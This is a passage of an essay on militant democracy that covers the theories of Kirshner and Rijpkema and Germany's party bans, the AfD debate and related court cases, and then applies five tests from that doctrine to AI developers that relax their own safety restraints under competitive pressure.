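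But that claim does not include a right to shut other people out. Kirshner imagines a woman who sincerely believes that she is twice as wise and virtuous as her fellow citizens and tries to cast two votes. The poll workers who stop her still treat her as a full citizen. He thinks the same is true when a court stops legislators from taking the vote away from a minority. This is his answer to an objection discussed in *Democratic equality and militant democracy* (Vinx, 2020), that restricting antidemocrats violates political equality. Equality gives each person a share in making decisions, but it does not guarantee that every possible decision will be open to them.

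Banning a party restricts people more than refusing a second ballot does. Members may also have joined for its policies on taxes or schools, and they lose their chosen way of pursuing those too. In Kirshner's theory, this loss matters morally even when the ban is justified, and officials must weigh it against the harm of doing nothing. The theory is "self-limiting" because everyone's interest in taking part is both the reason to defend democracy and a limit on how anyone may defend it. The state may act when some people interfere with others' participation, but only to restore that participation, not to improve democracy in other ways. Wherever possible, it should stop antidemocratic acts without excluding the people who commit them from politics.

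Duke Today gives the example of the Dixiecrats, southern Democrats who opposed their party's civil rights program in the late 1940s. Kirshner thinks the United States was right not to disenfranchise them. His book also discusses the far-right British National Party, Turkey's Islamist Welfare Party and the American Democratic Party during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. By his standard, the state has little reason to exclude a small party for offensive opinions alone, but a much stronger reason when a party's supporters use violence to keep people from voting, as white southerners did during Reconstruction.

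This answers much of the arbitrariness objection, because officials can look for interference with other people's rights instead of judging who sincerely believes in democracy. It also makes militant laws less useful to a government that wants to remove its rivals, although a dishonest official could still exaggerate the interference.

Officials who follow Kirshner's theory will sometimes act too late. It allows them to consider whether a group might imminently violate other people's rights, but a disciplined party may give no sign of this until it controls the police. Loewenstein thought that countries should have passed their laws against fascist movements soon after Hitler took power, because the movements became much harder to stop once they had taken root. But officials who follow his theory will sometimes punish people who would never have harmed anyone. Kirshner does not claim to have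 a rule that avoids both mistakes. He says only that officials will have to make difficult judgments, including when they decide not to act.

### Rijpkema and the power to undo mistakes

Bastiaan Rijpkema, a legal scholar at Leiden University, narrows the doctrine in another way. As Nitzschner explains, Rijpkema understands democracy as self-correction, a continuing process in which people make political decisions they can later revoke. He considers militant intervention justified when something fundamentally threatens that process.

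The test is whether people can undo a decision, so even a foolish decision can pass. A party may promise to nationalize every bank, because voters who regret the result can elect a government that privatizes them. But if a party cancels all future elections, voters have no peaceful way to reverse that decision. A state that followed Rijpkema would therefore have to tolerate a wide range of radical programs, including many that Loewenstein's contemporaries would have called subversive.

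One can also use his idea to reply to Kelsen without knowing which political values are right. Kelsen wanted minorities to have a chance of becoming majorities because any decision might be mistaken. If Kelsen is right about that, the ability to correct mistakes is worth protecting whatever the majority currently believes. A relativist can defend that ability without claiming that the antidemocrats' other opinions are false.

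Rijpkema and Kirshner would often agree, but Rijpkema wants to protect a democracy's capacity for self-correction, while Kirshner wants to protect people's share in the decisions that bind them. Suppose a government takes the vote away from a minority of 1% and leaves elections otherwise free. Kirshner would see a clear wrong, because these people have lost their share in those decisions. The country has less clearly lost its capacity for self-correction, since the other 99% could restore the minority's rights at the next election. A defender of Rijpkema might answer that a country corrects its mistakes badly when the people who suffer from them cannot vote. That is plausible, but it requires self-correction to mean more than being able to reverse a decision.

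Nitzschner welcomes both theories as improvements on Loewenstein but thinks they share a bias toward existing institutions. Before a state can defend the core of democracy, somebody has to say which institutions embody it. Once courts identify elections with that core, people who want to replace elections start to look like enemies of democracy. Nitzschner reports that Rijpkema explicitly accepts that a state could repress opposition to the institution of voting.

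This matters because some critics of elections are democrats. Some would rather choose lawmakers by lottery, for instance, and Kirshner agrees that such a system could respect citizens' equality. Nitzschner wants militant democrats to stop treating current institutions as unproblematic and to tolerate more uncertainty about what democracy requires. But militant democrats have to take some institutions for granted, or they would have nothing definite to defend. They could still let people campaign for lotteries, and even adopt lotteries, as long as citizens kept a peaceful way to bring elections back.

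## How Germany arms and limits its democracy

West Germany's founders had to write down which institutions they took for granted. Their constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, lets the state act against people and groups that attack the constitution's core, called the free democratic basic order, but makes the strongest powers hard to use. Reunified Germany kept this constitution, and in late 2026 its politicians are arguing over whether to use it against the AfD, the largest opposition party in the national parliament.

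The founders remembered how the Nazis had used the Weimar parliament. *Wehrhafte Demokratie* (Huber, 2025) quotes an April 1928 newspaper article in which Joseph Goebbels explained why his party wanted seats. The Nazis would arm themselves with democracy's own weapons, he wrote, and if democracy was stupid enough to give them free rail passes and salaries, that was its problem. Peter M. Huber, a law professor and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, adds that Loewenstein was already arguing in 1931 that parliament should exclude parties that rejected it, and that changing its rules of procedure might be enough. The Basic Law allows such exclusions but requires far more than a procedural change.

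### The five provisions

| Provision | Who starts it | Who decides | What they must show | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on an association, Article 9(2) | The federal or a state interior minister | The same minister, though the association can sue | Its aims or activities break criminal law, or oppose the constitutional order or international understanding | It must dissolve, and the state can take its assets |
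| Forfeiture of rights, Article 18 | The Bundestag (the elected chamber of parliament), the federal government or a state government | The Constitutional Court, by two thirds | A person abuses certain freedoms to fight the basic order | The person can no longer rely on some or all of those freedoms |
| Party ban, Article 21(2) and (4) | The Bundestag, the Bundesrat (the chamber of state governments) or the federal government; a state government if the party exists only there | The Constitutional Court, by two thirds | The party seeks to undermine or abolish the basic order, or to endanger the country's existence, and might succeed | It must dissolve and loses its seats, and nobody may found a substitute |
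| Exclusion from state funding, Article 21(3) and (4) | The Bundestag, the Bundesrat or the federal government | The Constitutional Court, by two thirds | The party is oriented toward the same aims, whatever its chances | It loses state money and tax advantages for six years but stays legal |
| Eternity clause, Article 79(3) | Anyone entitled to challenge a constitutional amendment, such as a quarter of the Bundestag | The Constitutional Court, by ordinary majority | The amendment touches a protected principle, such as human dignity or democracy | The amendment is void |

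Ministers ban associations far more often than the courts use the other powers, partly because no judge has to approve a ban beforehand. They must still show that the group takes a combative, aggressive stance toward the constitution's basic principles. According to Huber, federal ministers had issued 55 bans by mid-2020, which also covered 109 branches and substitute organizations. Most of the bans targeted groups that officials class as foreign extremists, and he notes that these bans drew little criticism.

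Forfeiture targets individuals, and the judges can tailor it. Huber's examples include barring someone from working as an editor but not as a publisher, or from joining open-air rallies but not indoor meetings. A statute also lets the court take away a person's right to vote. Huber thinks this is unconstitutional because Article 18 lists the freedoms a person can forfeit, and voting is not among them. Since the court opened in 1951, it has heard and rejected four applications for forfeiture, each of which took between four and eight years.

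The eternity clause limits the state itself. Two thirds of both chambers can amend most of the Basic Law, but no majority can abolish human dignity, democracy, the rule of law or the division of the country into states. Hitler's Enabling Act of 1933 had the appearance of legality because it passed parliament with the two-thirds majority that the Weimar constitution required. A party that tried the same today might still succeed, but it would have to break the law openly.

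The Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under this clause. It came close in 2004, over an amendment that let police bug private homes. Two judges thought the amendment itself was void. The majority upheld it by reading it narrowly, but ruled that much of the law implementing it was unconstitutional.

### Why only the Constitutional Court can ban a party

The Basic Law allows only the Constitutional Court to dissolve a party, because a minister with that power could use it against the opposition. Until the court rules, every other authority must treat the party as lawful. Lawyers call this the party privilege. Koch (2026), in *Parteiverbot und „politisches Ermessen“ am Beispiel der AfD*, describes Article 21 as protecting both democracy from hostile parties and parties from the authorities.

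The court cannot open a case itself. Politicians decide whether to apply for a ban, and judges then decide whether the evidence is sufficient. This division partly addresses the worry that such powers could fall into the wrong hands. But even if the verdict is not political, the application is, because the politicians who apply are usually the party's competitors.

The majority rule also protects the party. A ban needs the support of two thirds of the eight-judge panel that hears these cases, so six judges must agree, even if one is missing. The same rule applies to funding exclusions and forfeiture.

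### The bans of the 1950s

According to Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026), the court has banned only two parties in its 75 years. The first was the Socialist Reich Party (SRP), which former Nazis founded in 1949 and which won 11% of the vote in the state of Lower Saxony in 1951. The federal government applied for a ban that November, and the court granted it 11 months later.

In its SRP judgment, the court defined the free democratic basic order for the first time, as an order without arbitrary rule, based on the people's self-determination by majority and on freedom and equality. The principles it listed included human rights, the separation of powers, independent courts, and equal chances for several parties, including the right to form an opposition. The court found that the SRP resembled the Nazi party in its aims, organization and leaders, and cancelled its members' seats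 in parliament.

The government had applied to ban the Communist Party (KPD) in the same month, but the judges took almost five years to decide. By then the party was weak. Its share of the vote had fallen from 5.7% in 1949 to 2.2% in 1953, and it had lost all its seats in the Bundestag.

The court banned it anyway in August 1956. The judges said a party is unconstitutional only if it rejects the constitution's highest principles and also takes an actively combative, aggressive attitude toward the existing order. But they said such a party could be banned even if nobody could expect it to achieve its aims in the foreseeable future.

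Prosecutors then brought cases against thousands of people for continuing to work for the party or for groups close to it. In 1968, Communists founded a new party, the DKP, and the authorities let it operate.

### The NPD and the change of test

The federal government, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat next applied to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party founded in 1964. They all filed in 2001. The case collapsed in March 2003 because the intelligence services had paid informants in the party's leadership, so judges could not be sure which of the party's statements and actions were its own.

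According to Huber, four judges wanted to continue and three thought the informants were an obstacle to the proceedings. Continuing required six votes, so the case ended and the court never ruled on whether the NPD was unconstitutional. The authorities withdrew their informants from the party's leadership before the Bundesrat applied again in 2013.

This time the court did examine the party, and in January 2017 it found that the NPD wanted to replace the constitutional order with an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, which would violate the human dignity of everyone it excluded. The judges still refused to ban the party because it was too insignificant to achieve this.

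The judges reached that result by reinterpreting two words in Article 21, which applies to parties that "seek to" harm the basic order. In 1956, the court had taken these words to require a hostile aim and a combative attitude. In 2017, it also required what it called potentiality, meaning concrete and weighty evidence that the party's success is at least possible. The judges looked at the NPD's membership, money, election results, seats and influence on society. The party had won 1.3% in the 2013 federal election and had lost its last state parliament seats in 2016.

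The court can ban a party even if its success is unlikely and the danger is not imminent. But the court expressly gave up its 1956 view that a party's chances of success don't matter. The Communists might have avoided a ban under the new test, although the judges would have had to consider the support they received from East Germany.

The court also cut its definition of the basic order from the long list of 1952 to three elements: human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. It said a party does not attack that order merely by wanting to replace parliament with a system of popular votes, which partly answers Nitzschner's complaint that militant democrats treat existing institutions as sacred. Wanting a monarchy would not count as an attack either, even though the eternity clause stops parliament from abolishing the republic. German law therefore lets people campaign for some changes that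 parliament may not make.

Critics said the court had made the instrument useless. The legal scholar Jörn Ipsen, whom Huber cites, is among those who have examined the ban's future since the judgment. Timing is difficult because a party with no prospects is too weak to ban, but by the time it has real prospects it may have millions of voters. Banning it then would cause a far greater loss of representation and far more public anger. Huber, who took part in the judgment, accepts that the court made parties harder to ban and defends it for doing so. He argues that a ban has to remain a rare exception and that the stricter test keeps German law in line with the European Court of Human Rights, which asks whether there is a pressing social need for a ban.

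### Taking away the money

The 2017 judgment left the NPD entitled to state money, since German parties that win enough votes receive public funds. The European Court of Human Rights had treated the loss of funding as a milder alternative to a ban. The German judges responded that the Basic Law did not provide for this alternative and that only parliament could add it.

Parliament did so within six months. The new Article 21(3) applies to parties that are "oriented toward" harming the basic order, while the rule on bans applies to parties that "seek to" harm it. Huber points out this difference, which lets the court cut off a party's funds without showing potentiality.

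The court first excluded a party from state funding on January 23, 2024, when it barred the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat ("The Homeland"), for six years. It relied largely on its 2017 findings about the party and on the fact that little had changed since. The immediate loss was small because the party was winning too few votes to qualify for much funding. Exclusion would matter more to a large party, but if that party had real prospects, politicians would be asked why they had not sought a ban.

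### The Radicals Decree

The party privilege did not protect party members who wanted to work for the state. On January 28, 1972, Chancellor Willy Brandt and the heads of the state governments agreed to keep opponents of the constitution out of public service, which at the time included train drivers and postal workers as well as teachers and judges. Authorities began routinely asking the domestic intelligence service about applicants. By the most widely cited estimates, they vetted about 3.5 million people, rejected around 1,250 applicants and dismissed around 260 employees.

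Most of those affected were on the left, and many belonged to the DKP. The government had never applied to ban that party, so people lost careers for belonging to an organization that the state otherwise treated as legal.

The Constitutional Court largely approved of this in 1975. It held that civil servants must stand up for the free democratic basic order both on and off duty. Huber notes that a distant, neutral attitude is not enough. The authorities had to judge each person individually but could count party membership against them.

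Politicians lost confidence in the policy before the courts did. The federal government ended routine inquiries in 1979, though Bavaria kept them until 1991. Brandt later called the decree a mistake.

Dorothea Vogt taught German and French at a secondary school in Lower Saxony and had been an active member of the DKP since the 1970s. Nobody complained about her teaching or accused her of indoctrinating her pupils. The authorities suspended her in 1986 and then dismissed her for breaching her duty of loyalty. She got her job back in 1991, after a new state government repealed the decree.

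In *Vogt v. Germany* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 10 votes to 9 that Germany had violated Vogt's freedom of expression and association by dismissing her from her teaching job. The court accepted that Germany, given its history, could demand loyalty from civil servants, but it objected to how absolute the duty was. The duty applied equally to every civil servant, whatever the job, and covered private life as well as work. Vogt's post involved no security risk, and Germany had not banned her party. Dismissal was also especially harsh for a teacher, who had few other places to work.

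Germany still requires loyalty from its civil servants, soldiers and judges. Huber counts this duty among the tools of militant democracy, but he worries more about who enforces it. Usually a court must approve before the state dismisses a tenured civil servant, but Baden-Württemberg abolished that step and left dismissed officials to sue afterward. When the Constitutional Court upheld the change, Huber dissented. He thinks prior approval protects civil servants from pressure by ministers, and that a civil service able to resist ministers helps make a democracy hard to capture.

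### Compact and the speed of correction

On July 16, 2024, the federal interior ministry banned the company behind the far-right magazine *Compact* by treating the company as an association. Critics accused the ministry of using the law on associations to get around the constitutional ban on censorship. On August 14, the Federal Administrative Court suspended most of the ban's immediate effects, which allowed the magazine to publish again.

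The same court lifted the ban altogether in June 2025. It agreed with the ministry that the law on associations can apply to a media company. It also found that some of the magazine's material violated human dignity, including support for plans that treated citizens with foreign roots as second-class. But this material did not dominate the magazine's output enough to justify a ban. The judges held that much of the rest could be read as exaggerated but lawful criticism of migration policy.

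*Compact* was off the market for about a month, whereas Vogt lost more than four years of teaching and waited nine years for a judgment in her favor. The difference came mainly from interim relief, which let a court suspend the ban on *Compact* before deciding whether it was lawful. Reviewing a ban years later helps much less when a newspaper has already lost its readers or a party has missed an election.

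The courts have also ruled against less drastic measures. The Constitutional Court upheld a complaint by the right-wing weekly *Junge Freiheit* over its mention in an official report on extremism, because such a report can scare away readers, advertisers and contributors. It ruled for Bodo Ramelow, a Left Party politician whom the intelligence service had monitored. It also found that Angela Merkel and two of her ministers had breached their duty of neutrality by using the authority or resources of their offices against the AfD.

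### Huber's verdict and the evidence on bans

Huber considers whether these measures are well designed, open to abuse or ineffective, and his assessment is mostly favorable. He thinks the rules on parties work but the forfeiture of rights does not, and that the courts can correct most excesses. In his view, it matters how heavily the state uses these measures, and it should rely mainly on open argument. He does not consider getting rid of unpleasant competitors a legitimate purpose.

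Huber criticizes the intelligence service most sharply. Under a law of 1990, the service reported to the interior minister, who informed the public. It can now issue warnings directly, which Huber says has turned an agency that gathers information into a kind of "constitutional police". He doesn't assume bad faith, but officials whose job is to prevent threats will want to prevent as many as they can, so they are not the best people to protect the freedom of those they watch. That is a reason to have courts and separate agencies.

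Huber is less convincing about what the NPD cases achieved. He thinks the 2017 judgment helped speed the party's decline into irrelevance by denying that it had any potential to achieve its aims. The judgment may have helped, but the NPD was already losing voters to the AfD, which had a much better chance of electoral success.

The effects of the two bans of the 1950s are also hard to judge. Far-right parties did badly in the years after the SRP's ban, but the economy was also booming, and conservative parties were attracting former Nazi voters. The KPD had lost most of its support before the court banned it. With only two cases and so much else changing, nobody can say how these parties would have done without the bans.

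Bans on associations have made organizing harder, but they have also moved activists elsewhere. After ministers dissolved a series of neo-Nazi groups in the 1990s, many members formed loose local circles without formal membership, which left little to ban. Others joined the NPD, which was protected by the party privilege.

Better evidence on voters comes from the Netherlands, although it concerns a prosecution rather than a ban. In *The Good, the Bad and the Voter* (2015), van Spanje and de Vreese studied the decision to try the politician Geert Wilders for hate speech. Support for his party immediately rose by one to five percentage points among people who moderately favored the assimilation of minorities. This supports the fear that legal action can increase sympathy for its targets. But unlike a banned party, Wilders's party could still stand for election and collect those votes, so the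 finding is more relevant to the years while a case is pending than to what happens after a ban.

### The AfD's classification

The AfD has members in the Bundestag, the European Parliament and 15 of the 16 state parliaments. The intelligence service has treated it as a suspected extremist case since 2021, and the courts have upheld that label. On May 2, 2025, the service reclassified the whole party as "confirmed right-wing extremist".

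The service's main reason was that the AfD defines the German people by ethnic descent. It said the party did not regard German citizens with family roots in mainly Muslim countries as equal members of the nation, and that this view was the basis for its constant agitation against migrants and Muslims. The label makes closer surveillance easier and gives supporters of a ban an official finding to cite, but it is not a finding that the party is unconstitutional.

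The AfD sued three days later and won an interim order on February 26. Under the order in VG Köln's *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (2026), the service may not use or publicize the new label until the Cologne Administrative Court decides the main case. The service also had to delete its announcement.

The AfD had argued that it used the idea of an ethnic people only descriptively and that conservative politicians made comparable statements. It said that by "remigration" it meant the lawful return of foreigners who had no right to stay. It also pointed out that the authorities had not classified seven of its state branches and treated six more only as suspected cases.

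Koch quotes the court's findings that some of the AfD's open demands are incompatible with human dignity, and that it is sufficiently certain that efforts against the basic order exist within the party. But Courthouse News Service's *German court rules spy service may not label AfD ‘extremist’ for now* (2026) reported that the judges did not think these efforts defined the party as a whole. Il Sole 24 Ore added that the judges were not sufficiently certain that "remigration" meant indiscriminately expelling residents with a migrant background.

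Courts have been less receptive to challenges from individual branches. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Beschwerde von niedersächsischer AfD gegen Hochstufung erfolglos* (2026) reported that an appeals court had rejected the Lower Saxony branch's attempt to block its upgraded classification. The service in Saxony-Anhalt has listed the branch there as confirmed extremist since 2023.

Such labels have consequences even before a court bans a party. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* reports that in August 2026 Brandenburg's government prohibited AfD advertising and other party material in schools, citing the classification of the AfD's state branch. This prohibition is hard to reconcile with the party privilege, at least if other parties may still distribute their material in schools.

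### The argument over a ban

As of early December 2026, nobody has applied to ban the AfD. The party is large enough that potentiality would hardly be an obstacle. Applicants would mainly have to prove that hostile aims shape the party as a whole, and the Cologne judges found the evidence for this insufficient. Koch warns against reading too much into classification cases, because the legal conditions for monitoring a party differ from those for banning one. Even so, an application that relied on the same evidence would probably start from a weak position.

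Support for proceedings to ban the AfD has grown. In August, n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reported that at least 1,051 lawyers had signed an open letter demanding an immediate application. Later that month, Defense Minister Boris Pistorius, a Social Democrat, and Cem Özdemir, the Green premier of Baden-Württemberg, proposed a narrower case against the party's ethnic-nationalist wing, focusing on four eastern state branches. According to n-tv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026), they did not expect a ban on the entire party. Because the court can limit a ban to an independent part of a party, a narrower case would be easier to prove and would deprive fewer people of their party.

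Koch goes further and argues that the government and parliament have a duty to apply if they believe a party meets the conditions. The Basic Law says such a party "is" unconstitutional, and he thinks politicians cannot leave that unresolved forever just because a case would be inconvenient. The Constitutional Court has held since 1956 that the government and parliament may choose to fight a party with arguments instead, and it repeated this in passing in 2024. Koch's reading would make it harder for politicians to time an application for their own advantage, but it would also commit them to a case they might lose.

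Opponents of a ban include Boris Rhein, the conservative premier of Hesse, who says a case could last for years and still fail, according to Correctiv. Markus Söder, the leader of Bavaria's Christian Social Union (CSU), warns that a case could make the AfD a martyr. The legal scholar Frauke Rostalski argues that it could damage citizens' trust in the state and would not remove the concerns about migration, the economy and security that win the party votes. Federal Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt, also of the CSU, wants to "govern away" the AfD instead of banning it, Bayerische Staatszeitung reported.

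Some conservatives take a middle position. Chancellor Friedrich Merz considers the hurdles very high but has not ruled out action against the ethnic-nationalist wing. Hendrik Wüst, the premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, wants federal and state experts to examine every legal option, including measures short of a ban. In a poll of 1,000 people in late May, 47% opposed a ban and 38% supported one.

Correctiv is itself part of the dispute. The debate gained momentum after it reported on a November 2023 meeting in Potsdam. By its account, AfD politicians and others at the meeting discussed pressuring citizens with migrant backgrounds to leave Germany. Huber calls much of that account the interpretation of activist journalists and cites a Hamburg court ruling that barred a political group from repeating one version of it.

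The AfD's success in Saxony-Anhalt's election has made the question more urgent. Its candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, will stand for premier in the state parliament on December 8 and could become the first AfD politician to head a state government. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *SPD-Ressortchefs fordern Prüfung von AfD-Verbot* (2026) reported that Social Democratic ministers from three states had called for an examination of a ban ahead of the interior ministers' meeting in Hamburg on December 2. The proposal was not on the official agenda, and the conservatives did not support even a working group. Many conservatives want to wait for the Cologne court, whose main hearing begins on March 10, 2027.

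Alice Weidel, the AfD's co-leader, nevertheless expects an application to ban the party in 2027, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *AfD-Parteichefin Alice Weidel rechnet 2027 mit Verbotsantrag* (2026). The second NPD case took just over three years. At that pace, the court would rule in 2030, after the next regular federal election.

Governments are preparing to work with an AfD minister without giving that minister a veto. The interior ministers' conference has dropped its unanimity rule, so 13 of the 16 states can now act together. The Bundestag has passed a reform that would let the intelligence services restrict cooperation with a state if there is concrete evidence that sharing information would seriously harm overriding security interests. Neither measure stops people from voting for the AfD or stops the party from governing a state it has won.

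## Which tests carry over from a state to a company

Germany limits its defensive powers through courts, special majorities and core constitutional principles that no majority can remove. An AI company that loosens its safety rules because its rivals have weaker ones reasons much as a militant democracy does, but it lacks most of these protections.

Legal scholars have already applied militant democracy to technology companies. Huq's *Militant Democracy Comes to the Metaverse?* (2023) and Netanel's *Applying Militant Democracy* treat social media platforms as the possible threat and the state as the defender. Haupt (2025) notes that American commentators increasingly took up the doctrine after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The nearest precedent is the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Containing authoritarianism in the digital age* (2021), which applies the German doctrine to the questions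 of when platforms may remove posts or users and who should supervise a private company that does so. These works concern restrictions on someone else, and the comparison with a developer that lifts a restriction on itself appears to be new.

### The two cases side by side

In both cases, a body suspends a rule that expresses its values because others who ignore the rule would otherwise win.

| | Militant democracy | AI developer |
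|---|---|---|
| Value defended | People's equal share in governing themselves | Keeping the risk of an AI catastrophe low |
| Defender | The state | A company that considers itself careful |
| Threat | A party that would use political freedom to abolish it | Rivals that build equally powerful AI with weaker safeguards |
| Rule set aside | Every party may compete | A restraint, such as a duty to pause |
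| Who bears the cost | The party, its members and its voters | Anyone whom the company's models might harm |

Open competition between parties is part of democracy, so banning a party always sacrifices some democracy, even when the ban is justified. A pause, however, is only a means to safety. If pausing alone really made the world more dangerous, a company could drop the pause without giving up any safety, though it would still have broken a promise. In this respect, the developer's case is easier to make than the state's, though the other differences mostly make it harder.

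### What the differences do to the argument

When a state bans a party, it takes away the party's means of winning, but a developer that drops a restraint leaves its rivals as free as they were and adds a risk of the same kind as the one it fears. It is like a democratic party answering a fascist private army by raising its own, which might work but would put a second army in the streets. The developer has to prevent more danger than it adds, which it can do only by influencing companies it does not control.

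Another difference is that a democracy embodies the value it defends, so its citizens lose their democracy if the state falls to its enemies. If a careful company falls behind, other companies, governments and universities can still work on safety, although the company's investors lose money.

A company can still guard public values. Verfassungsblog's *Private Power, Public Values* (2026) argues that companies sometimes defend constitutional rights against governments, citing Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But it also warns that companies may put business first if nobody can hold them to account. It quotes the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who compares private governors to "enlightened despots" who may do what people want but reserve the right to act arbitrarily.

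When a developer relaxes its rules, most of the people who bear the added risk have no say. In Germany, by contrast, voters elect the politicians who apply for a party ban, and the party gets a hearing in court. A farmer in Peru who might die in an engineered epidemic is probably neither a customer nor a shareholder of the developer. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI in general, that others are choosing the public's trade-offs for it "in the dark". A developer can answer that the farmer also bears the risk from its rivals, and is better off if loosening the rule lowers the total risk. That is a reason to expect the farmer to agree, but the farmer would have to trust a risk estimate from a company that profits from a favorable answer.

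There is also no constitution above the company. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to the rules, and the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic need not publish a change before the day it takes effect. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good.

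Public law fills part of this gap. California's SB 53 has required some disclosures since January 2026, although Anthropic describes the RSP as voluntary. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks, but Just Security considers it vague about the kind and extent of the measures required. A developer can therefore often drop a restraint without breaking the law.

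The last difference is that each rival may see itself as the careful one. Anthropic acknowledges that developers can have very different views of what good risk assessment looks like. Suppose three companies each test their models for two months before release, and each is convinced the other two test badly. The first cuts its testing to one month to keep up. The second, which already distrusted the first, sees it testing even less and makes the same cut. The third then does the same. All three now test for half as long and none has gained on the others, but each believes it acted to stop a careless rival from winning.

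Political parties also accuse one another of endangering democracy, but in Germany no one can ban a party until a court has ruled on the accusation. AI developers have no such court, so an argument that might be sound for one careful company is self-defeating if every company acts on it.

### A law that binds every developer

The closer counterpart of militant democracy is therefore a law that binds every frontier developer, including the one that asked for it. Such a law would restrain careless companies instead of loosening the careful one's own restraints. Voters could remove the legislators who passed it, and courts could review how officials used it.

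Anthropic agrees with much of this. It writes in its policy that the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Amodei wants Congress to require testing and outside evaluation, and in June Anthropic (2026) proposed a legal duty to disclose results and incidents. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also asks for governments to have the power to block or deter dangerous releases. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the duties would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. OpenAI has also proposed a federal framework, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*.

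An earlier proposal, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, argues that if the law requires disclosures, companies cannot withdraw them as their models become more powerful. This reason for such laws also applies to Anthropic's own restraints.

Private rules may even delay public ones. *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (Gantt, 2026) is mainly about Anthropic's limits on military use of its models, but its argument extends to safety frameworks. When a company's promise seems to solve a problem, voters and legislators feel less urgency about solving it themselves. Gantt thinks an illusion of protection is more dangerous than a visible lack of it. This strengthens the candor argument for the February 2026 rewrite, but only if Anthropic would have broken its promise to pause.

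A defender of Anthropic could reply that nobody will listen to a company that asks for a law unless it is at the frontier. This is plausible, because legislators want to hear from people who have seen what the newest models can do, and a company is more credible when it asks for limits on its own best products than on products it cannot match. But being at the frontier also gives a company the influence to weaken a law, which is what critics feared from the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. A developer that relies on this reply should be able to name the law it is pressing for and say what it would have to give up under that law.

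A binding law would also bring some of militant democracy's dangers. Verfassungsblog notes that state control over technology firms may protect rights in a stable democracy but enable more restrictions where democratic institutions are weak. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* warns that fear of AI could drive democracies to emergency powers. A national law also applies only within that country, so Anthropic wants countries to harmonize their rules.

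Until such a law exists, developers will keep deciding for themselves, and outsiders need a way to tell whether a company is defending safety or only its own position. German practice and the debate about militant democracy suggest five tests. A developer could fail one of them and do no harm, but if it wants to justify itself as a militant democracy does, it should accept the conditions that make militant democracy tolerable.

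### Test 1: a concrete threat with a real prospect of success

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) calls a party ban the sharpest weapon a democratic state has against an organized enemy, but a double-edged one. The potentiality requirement limits bans to parties that might achieve their aims. A developer should likewise be able to name the rival it fears and have evidence that this rival could soon have a comparably dangerous model and that its safeguards are worse.

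The evidence about a rival's safeguards matters most. Some rival can nearly always catch up within months, so if that possibility alone justified relaxing restraints, a developer could excuse almost anything. Losing customers to an equally careful company doesn't justify it either, because that threatens the developer's income rather than safety.

A developer might cancel a month of safety evaluations because a competitor is about to release a new model that has already passed the same evaluations. The developer would fail this test, even though waiting might lose it sales.

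### Test 2: a measure that protects the value and has no milder substitute

German law on party bans supports this test only indirectly. Once a party meets the conditions for a ban, the Federal Constitutional Court does not separately ask whether a ban would be proportionate. But the court did consider necessity in the NPD case. According to its *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), a ban was not necessary, and the state should counter the party's intimidation and threats with police powers and criminal law. The *Compact* ruling supports the test more directly, as does Kirshner's view that a state should, wherever it can, stop antidemocratic acts without excluding people.

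To pass the test, a developer must show that loosening the restraint would lower the total risk, not just that it would keep the company competitive. It must also show that no smaller change would lower the risk as much.

Suppose a developer has outside experts test each model for three months, and a reckless rival is two months from release. The developer could pay for a larger team and finish in seven weeks, or release the model only to vetted users at first. If it abolishes outside testing instead, it fails the test however reckless the rival is.

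### Test 3: a decision by someone other than the defender

Only judges can ban a party in Germany. This matters even when officials mean well, for the reasons Malkopoulou and Norman give in objecting to discretionary power. A developer that wants to loosen a restraint should likewise need permission from someone who has nothing to gain from the decision.

This test is the hardest to transfer, because no court exists for the purpose. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's paper on platforms faced the same problem and offered only tentative ideas, such as councils elected by users. Still, a company could sign a contract that gives an outside panel the final word.

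Suppose a developer wants to skip a pause and asks permission from five scientists who own none of its shares. The developer passes the test only if the scientists can refuse and its chief executive cannot overrule them, because otherwise they are only advisers.

### Test 4: a core that cannot be touched

The eternity clause protects only a few principles, and the Constitutional Court has also defined the free democratic basic order narrowly. A developer needs a similarly short list of things it will not do, whatever its rivals do. If the list is too long, the company will be tempted to abandon all of it under pressure. If there is no list, the company could point to a reckless enough rival to justify anything.

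A company's board can usually change whatever rules the company writes, so the core rules need outside support, such as a statute or a contract. A published standard is weaker but still useful. A Heinrich Böll Foundation publication mentions the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, which companies can adopt but cannot rewrite.

Suppose a developer's list includes a duty to tell the authorities about any dangerous ability it finds in its models. A rival hides such findings and releases its models sooner. The developer may respond by shortening its own tests if it meets the other conditions, but it fails if it also hides findings.

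### Test 5: a limit in time, with a way back

Loewenstein gave no test for when emergency measures should end, and Estonia's "temporary" suspension of party politics showed the danger of leaving this open. By contrast, a German party's exclusion from state funding expires after six years. Rijpkema wants people to be able to reverse their decisions.

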